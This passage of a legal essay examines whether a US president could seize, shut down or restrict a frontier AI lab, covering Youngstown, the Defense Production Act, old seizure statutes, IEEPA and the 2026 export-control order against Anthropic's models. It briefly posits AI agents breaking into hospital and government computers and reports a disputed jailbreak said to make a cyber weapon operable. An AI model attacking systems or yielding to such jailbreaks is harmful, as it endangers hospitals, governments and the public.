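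A third argument relies on Frankfurter's idea that long practice can be a "gloss" on the words "executive Power". The idea returned to the news in January 2026, after President Trump sent forces into Venezuela and ousted its president. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown ‘Gloss’ Idea* (2026), law professor Franklin Rosenblatt placed the operation in Jackson's third category because the United States has ratified the UN Charter, which forbids such uses of force. He predicted that the administration's lawyers would try to avoid that category by pointing to past practice. One precedent was a once-secret Justice Department opinion that William Barr wrote before the 1989 invasion of Panama, which concluded that a president may override the Charter.

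Whatever its merits for Venezuela, the argument is weak when applied to an AI lab. A practice must be long and unquestioned to count as a gloss. The list of military actions abroad is long, and Vinson could already cite a count of 125 incidents in 1952. Among seizures of businesses, Frankfurter found only the three from 1941 comparable. That practice is also no longer unquestioned, because the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1952.

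The president might have a stronger case if he presented the takeover as foreign policy and the lab as an asset in a contest with China. Bloomberg Government expects ambitious executive lawyers to prefer *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), which they read as making the president the nation's "sole organ" in foreign affairs. Jackson was ready to give the commander in chief great latitude against the outside world, but not when he turned his power inward on a lawful economic dispute. Seizing a lab in San Francisco would turn that power inward, even if the lab's competitors are in Beijing.

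The remaining argument is that AI is itself a weapon. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls it a weapon of mass destruction, and Aschenbrenner expected officials to see superintelligence similarly. But Truman's executive order described steel as a component of "substantially all" weapons, and Jackson still denied that the military could seize property without legal authority just because it was important or even essential to the armed forces. Calling a model a weapon gives Congress an excellent reason to legislate, but it does not transfer that power to the president. The argument is stronger if a model is already doing damage, but the natural response then is to switch it off, which does not require taking over the company.

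### Switching off a data center for 72 hours

Suppose AI agents running in one data center are breaking into hospital and government computers, and the company cannot or will not stop them. The president orders the data center shut down for 72 hours.

A president who issues a three-day order covering one building to stop a computer attack still needs a source of power, but he has a much better argument than Truman had. Truman's order let the secretary of commerce make some of the continuing decisions about wages, prices and customers that running a business requires, whereas stopping an attack takes one decision, and the need for it ends when the attack does. Such an order also looks much less like a statute than Truman's did to Justice Black. Breaking into computers is already a federal crime, so the president would be stopping something Congress has forbidden.

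Some older cases also help the president. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a president needed no specific statute to assign a bodyguard to a justice. In the government brief that Vinson later quoted against him, John W. Davis drew from that case the rule that the president may act to protect the agencies and property of the government, as long as he performs specific acts and neither legislates nor disregards the wishes of Congress. If the agents were inside federal systems, a 72-hour order would fit this rule well. In *United States v. Russell* (1872), a case about three river steamers the army seized during the Civil War, the justices wrote that officers may seize or even destroy private property in "immediate and impending public danger". The government had to prove the emergency and pay in full.

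The 1952 concurrences also left open whether a president could seize property in two other situations. Justice Burton's was a threatened attack, and Justice Frankfurter's was a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. The president's lawyers would be wise to include Frankfurter's terms in an order seizing a lab.

None of this authorizes the president to act alone. Frankfurter wrote that he would exceed his authority by saying anything about the cases he had set aside, and Justice Douglas thought that even a week's seizure needed Congress's approval. Russell's steamers were taken in wartime. A president who has time to draft an executive order may also well have time to go to court. During the Pullman railroad strike of the 1890s, President Cleveland's lawyers obtained an injunction to keep trains and mail moving, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *In re Debs*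 (1895). Judges can work quickly, as the court of appeals did in 1952 when it suspended the order against Sawyer on the day it was issued.

Even so, the president would probably win if the attack was real and the order was no broader than necessary. The order could be too broad, because a data center may serve many customers who have nothing to do with the agents, and cutting its outside connections might be enough. But no court is likely to stop the order in time. In 1952 the first ruling against Truman took about three weeks. At that pace, a 72-hour shutdown would be over before a court ruled, and the company could only sue for money. The time limit is therefore the company's main protection. If the president kept renewing the order every three days, a court should treat the renewals as one long shutdown.

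### Six months, or a ban on training

A six-month order is much harder to defend. The case for acting alone is that Congress has no time to act, but six months is plenty. Congress passed its huge Covid spending within weeks, and Frankfurter thought that warnings of danger usually come early enough for lawmakers to start acting. Once the agents have stopped, the case for the remaining months depends on a prediction that they might do it again. Weighing that risk against the harm to the company and its customers is ordinary regulation. A court might accept the first days of such an order and reject the rest.

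The legal case for a ban on all future training is weaker still, even though the company would keep all its chips and files. The ban would cover work that has harmed nobody, with no end date, under a general rule the president made himself. Black's objection to lawmaking by executive order did not depend on who controlled the steel mills, and it applies more directly to a training ban than to the 72-hour order. The president would be enacting on his own a stricter law than the licensing law that Congress has not passed.

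### What the government would owe

A president's offer to pay for a lab would not make seizing it lawful. Vinson wrote that the companies were assured of just compensation if the taking was "not otherwise unlawful", and Black doubted that owners could recover anything for an unlawful one. Owners can therefore count on payment only if the president already has the authority that the payment is supposed to replace. Even if payment made up the owners' loss, the president would still have used a power that belongs to Congress.

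The government would owe compensation even if the president promised to give the company back. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation for its temporary wartime control of a coal mine. Justice Douglas relied on that case in *Youngstown* (1952) when he wrote that even a short seizure requires compensation.

Whether a shutdown counts as a taking is less clear, because the government does not use the property. Porcaro, however, thinks shareholders have an easier case for an "effective taking" when the government shuts a company down than when it keeps the business running. For a 72-hour order, the government could argue that nobody has a property right to let machines break into other people's computers. That argument is less convincing in the sixth month of a shutdown, when the company may still be paying for computing power it is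 not allowed to use.

Compensating the owners of a whole frontier lab would be enormously expensive. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on November 19, 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and about $1.75 trillion at the close. A court that relied on the market price would have to choose when to measure it, and on that day the choice could have changed the compensation by about $260 billion. Rumors of a seizure would presumably push the price down, so the owners would ask for the earlier price, and perhaps for the premium that a buyer usually pays for control.

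The government may have a much cheaper way to take over Anthropic, because two special shares control the company, as Porcaro points out. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and the other gives a company owned by the founders 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither carries any claim to Anthropic's economic value, so the government could take both and argue that it owed little. The ordinary shareholders would sue, but their case might be weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. Porcaro thinks a court might be skeptical of the maneuver and the price would probably not be zero, though it could be far below the company's full value.

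A discount that large would weaken Congress's control over spending. No president could find $1.75 trillion without a vote, but one might find a few billion in money that Congress has already approved, as President Trump did for the stake in Intel. In 1956 Congress also created a standing fund that pays most court judgments against the United States, so owners who sued and won might not need a new appropriation. Douglas's argument that the branch that pays must authorize the seizure is therefore a weaker practical check than it was in 1952. The legal requirement is still the same for two shares as for the whole company, because the price of property does not affect who may take it.

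## Whether existing statutes supply the missing authority

In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls from a growing number of AI executives for a slowdown and better regulation. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also said that the government could already rein in dangerous AI with the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). If he is right, *Youngstown* is not much of an obstacle, because Truman lost that case for lack of a statute authorizing the seizure.

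### What changes when the president cites a statute

A president who cites a statute is claiming to act with Congress's authorization, the first of Justice Jackson's three categories. The dispute is then over what the statute means rather than what the Constitution allows, and the courts may have less to review.

In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had not followed the base-closing law. The Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It distinguished *Youngstown* as a case in which the government had claimed no statutory authority at all. The Court also said that judges cannot review how a president uses discretion that a law gives him. They can still decide what the law covers. A judge might defer to a president who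 says that national defense requires a lab's computing power, but still rule that a power to "allocate" computing does not include a power to own the lab.

Companies have even fewer grounds for challenging export controls in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or entirely exceeds the statute. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass because it rarely succeeds. A president may therefore do better in court by relying on a doubtful statute than by openly claiming inherent power.

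### The Defense Production Act

The DPA's main powers to compel companies are in Title I. The president can put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, which agencies do routinely, and he can make a company accept and perform a contract. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but has barely used it since. President Biden used Title VII, which is much milder, to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, under an executive order that has since been rescinded.

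On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, most likely Title I, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted all AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" and gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree.

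Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes two demands that Hegseth might have been making. The milder is for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue this is an existing product on new terms, and rely on the broad language about conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service, so the Pentagon was asking for something it sells to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language gives the government a slightly stronger argument here.

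The harsher demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude without its built-in refusals, looks much more like an order for a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, notes that some agencies believe they can compel a company to make things it does not ordinarily supply, but he thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The DPA's own regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. Retraining would also raise the unsettled First Amendment question of whether a company's choices in training a model are expression.

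Neither demand would make the government an owner. Under Title I, the company gets paid and keeps its shareholders and managers, although executives who willfully disobey risk up to a year in prison. The power to requisition property lapsed with Title II. Title III lets the government support industry with loans, purchases and subsidies, but it is not a practical way to buy a frontier lab. Its main purchasing section requires an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on a single industrial shortfall, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains.

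The allocation power comes closest to authorizing a takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a government monopoly on computing power that depends on it, and the text is broad enough to make that a serious argument. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significant dislocation in that market. He could plausibly make those findings about advanced chips. But the law was written to get supplies to the military, and it is harder to believe that Congress also meant it to let him close an industry to everyone else.

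The Act may soon expire. A stopgap funding bill that became law on September 2 moved its expiry from the end of September to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). As of November 30, Congress had not passed another stopgap, though senators expected one that would run into February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). A new stopgap would keep Title I in force only if it also extended the Act. The Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

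H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the Act to 2031 but allow the president to use the Title I priorities power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would also bar him from controlling the civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days, so the allocation power could not be used for a permanent monopoly on computing.

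### The laws that still allow plant seizures

The Selective Service Act of 1948 gave the president a seizure power that Truman did not use, and it remains law at 50 U.S.C. § 3816. It still applies only when a producer refuses or fails to fill a compulsory order. The president may place such an order with anyone whose plant, mine or other facility can produce what is ordered, but only for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for the government's atomic energy work.

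A president could try to use the 1948 law against a lab that refused to supply a military version of its model. The main difficulty is whether a model counts as one of the "articles" the law covers. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the same word in a trade law meant material things and did not cover digital files sent over the internet. The ruling concerned a different statute, but a lab would cite it, and the 1948 law is older than the software industry. Government lawyers might get around the problem by ordering the model on a physical drive, but that seems a weak basis for seizing a company.

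A data center fits "other facility" more easily, since a lab produces its models there. But the law covers only a facility of the person who received the order, and labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies. The law also requires that Congress authorize the article *exclusively* for the military, but a frontier model is mostly a civilian product. Most importantly, the law lets the government take a plant to produce what it ordered, so it doesn't help a president who wants a lab to stop training.

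A similar provision, formerly section 2538 of Title 10, applies in time of war or when war is imminent. It lets the president order necessary products from a manufacturer and take over a plant if its owner refuses. It covers plants equipped to manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or readily convertible to making them. "Supplies" may be slightly broader than "articles", but the government would still have to persuade a judge that training a model is manufacturing. Unlike the 1948 law, this provision allows seizure only when the owner refuses, so a lab that tried to fill the order and failed would keep its plant.

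### Communications, foreign property and the tariff ruling

Section 606 of the Communications Act lets a president who has proclaimed a war or a threat of war close wire communication facilities, or put them under government control with compensation. The president's power over radio stations also covers other national emergencies. The section fairly clearly covers the cables that connect a data center to the internet, although Congress was thinking of telephone exchanges and broadcasters. It might therefore let the president cut off a data center whose AI agents were attacking other computers, if he could tie the attack to a threat of war. It has no provision on ownership of the models inside the data center.

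IEEPA, the emergency law that President Carter used to freeze Iranian assets, covers any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Any publicly traded company is likely to have foreign shareholders, so a president might claim the power to freeze a lab's transactions. He would first have to declare an emergency over a threat that comes in substantial part from outside the United States, which would be hard to show if the danger is an American model. Even then, the Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of foreign-owned property. It also protects the flow of "informational materials", which might include what a model writes.

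The Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly in February 2026. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six justices held that the president's power under the Act to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear language from Congress before courts read a statute to grant power of vast economic or political importance. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

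The major questions doctrine got only three votes in the tariff case, but it could probably cause more trouble than that suggests for a president who used an old statute to take over a lab. The three dissenters, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, have applied it to domestic programs. Kavanaugh objected in the tariff case that it does not belong in foreign affairs, which would not help a president taking over an American company. Rozenshtein points out that the DPA is less exposed to the doctrine than IEEPA because Congress wrote it to give the president power over private industry. The doctrine would not threaten a priority order for an existing model, but it would threaten a claim that "allocate" covers the whole AI industry.

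### The June 2026 order

The government's most forceful action against an AI company so far relied on export control law. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), and Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

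The two sides gave very different accounts of the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

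Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

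These accounts conflict mainly on how serious the jailbreak was, and the public evidence does not settle that question. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which makes the order look less like a response to a general danger.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it now needs an export license for a named item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been nearly this broad. The letter cited two provisions. One is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.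 The other is a section of the 2018 Act that covers "interim controls" for emerging technologies essential to national security.

Both are a poor fit for an order against all foreign nationals. The regulation covers particular countries, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. The section on interim controls helps the government more, because it expressly mentions informing a person that a license is required. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment, and Anthropic could question whether officials had done that for Fable.

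A larger question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Under Commerce's rules, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights probably qualifies, but an ordinary user receives only answers to prompts. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules.

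Commerce could reply that access to a model is different, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review's counterargument is an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet Commerce does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good, but it covers only foreigners in the United States.

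*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) sets out another argument for the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might qualify. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign access also blocks harmless ones, such as help with a spreadsheet. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two, which is again the disputed question about the jailbreak.

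In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked that power. The bill is not proof, because Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt, but it counts against Commerce's claim to have had the power all along.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded Commerce's statutory authority and also invoked the protection for informational materials. Three days later, Commerce dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce's letter cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's promise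 to work with the government on standards and releases. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, so Legion was now asking a court to block an order that no longer applied. Such a case normally ends without a ruling unless the judge thinks the government is likely to do it again.

The models were unavailable for 18 days, less time than it took the steel companies to get their first ruling against Truman. The president did not have to claim inherent power, and the government seized nothing. But the order worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. A lab that verified nationality could keep serving Americans under the same order, and its American researchers could keep training new models. Export law is therefore an effective way to interrupt a lab's business without warning, but it is a weak basis for a lasting ban and no basis for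 the government to take ownership.

### The supply chain designation

The Pentagon never carried out its DPA threat. When Anthropic refused its terms, Trump told all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using the company's tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Procurement law provides this label for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying. Rozenshtein observed that the label was hard to reconcile with the threat made three days earlier, since a DPA order would have assumed that the military could not do without Claude.

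Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other statute while it considered the case. Anthropic was still challenging the blacklisting in mid-June, when Rozenshtein called the designation legally dubious.

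*Youngstown* offers Anthropic little help here, because the government took no property and has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. The company's better arguments are that the statutes require a real security risk and that the First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a critic. The Pentagon's position is weakest where the designation reaches beyond its own purchases. The Pentagon can stop buying Claude without any special power, but it needs a statute to make its contractors stop using Claude in nonmilitary work.
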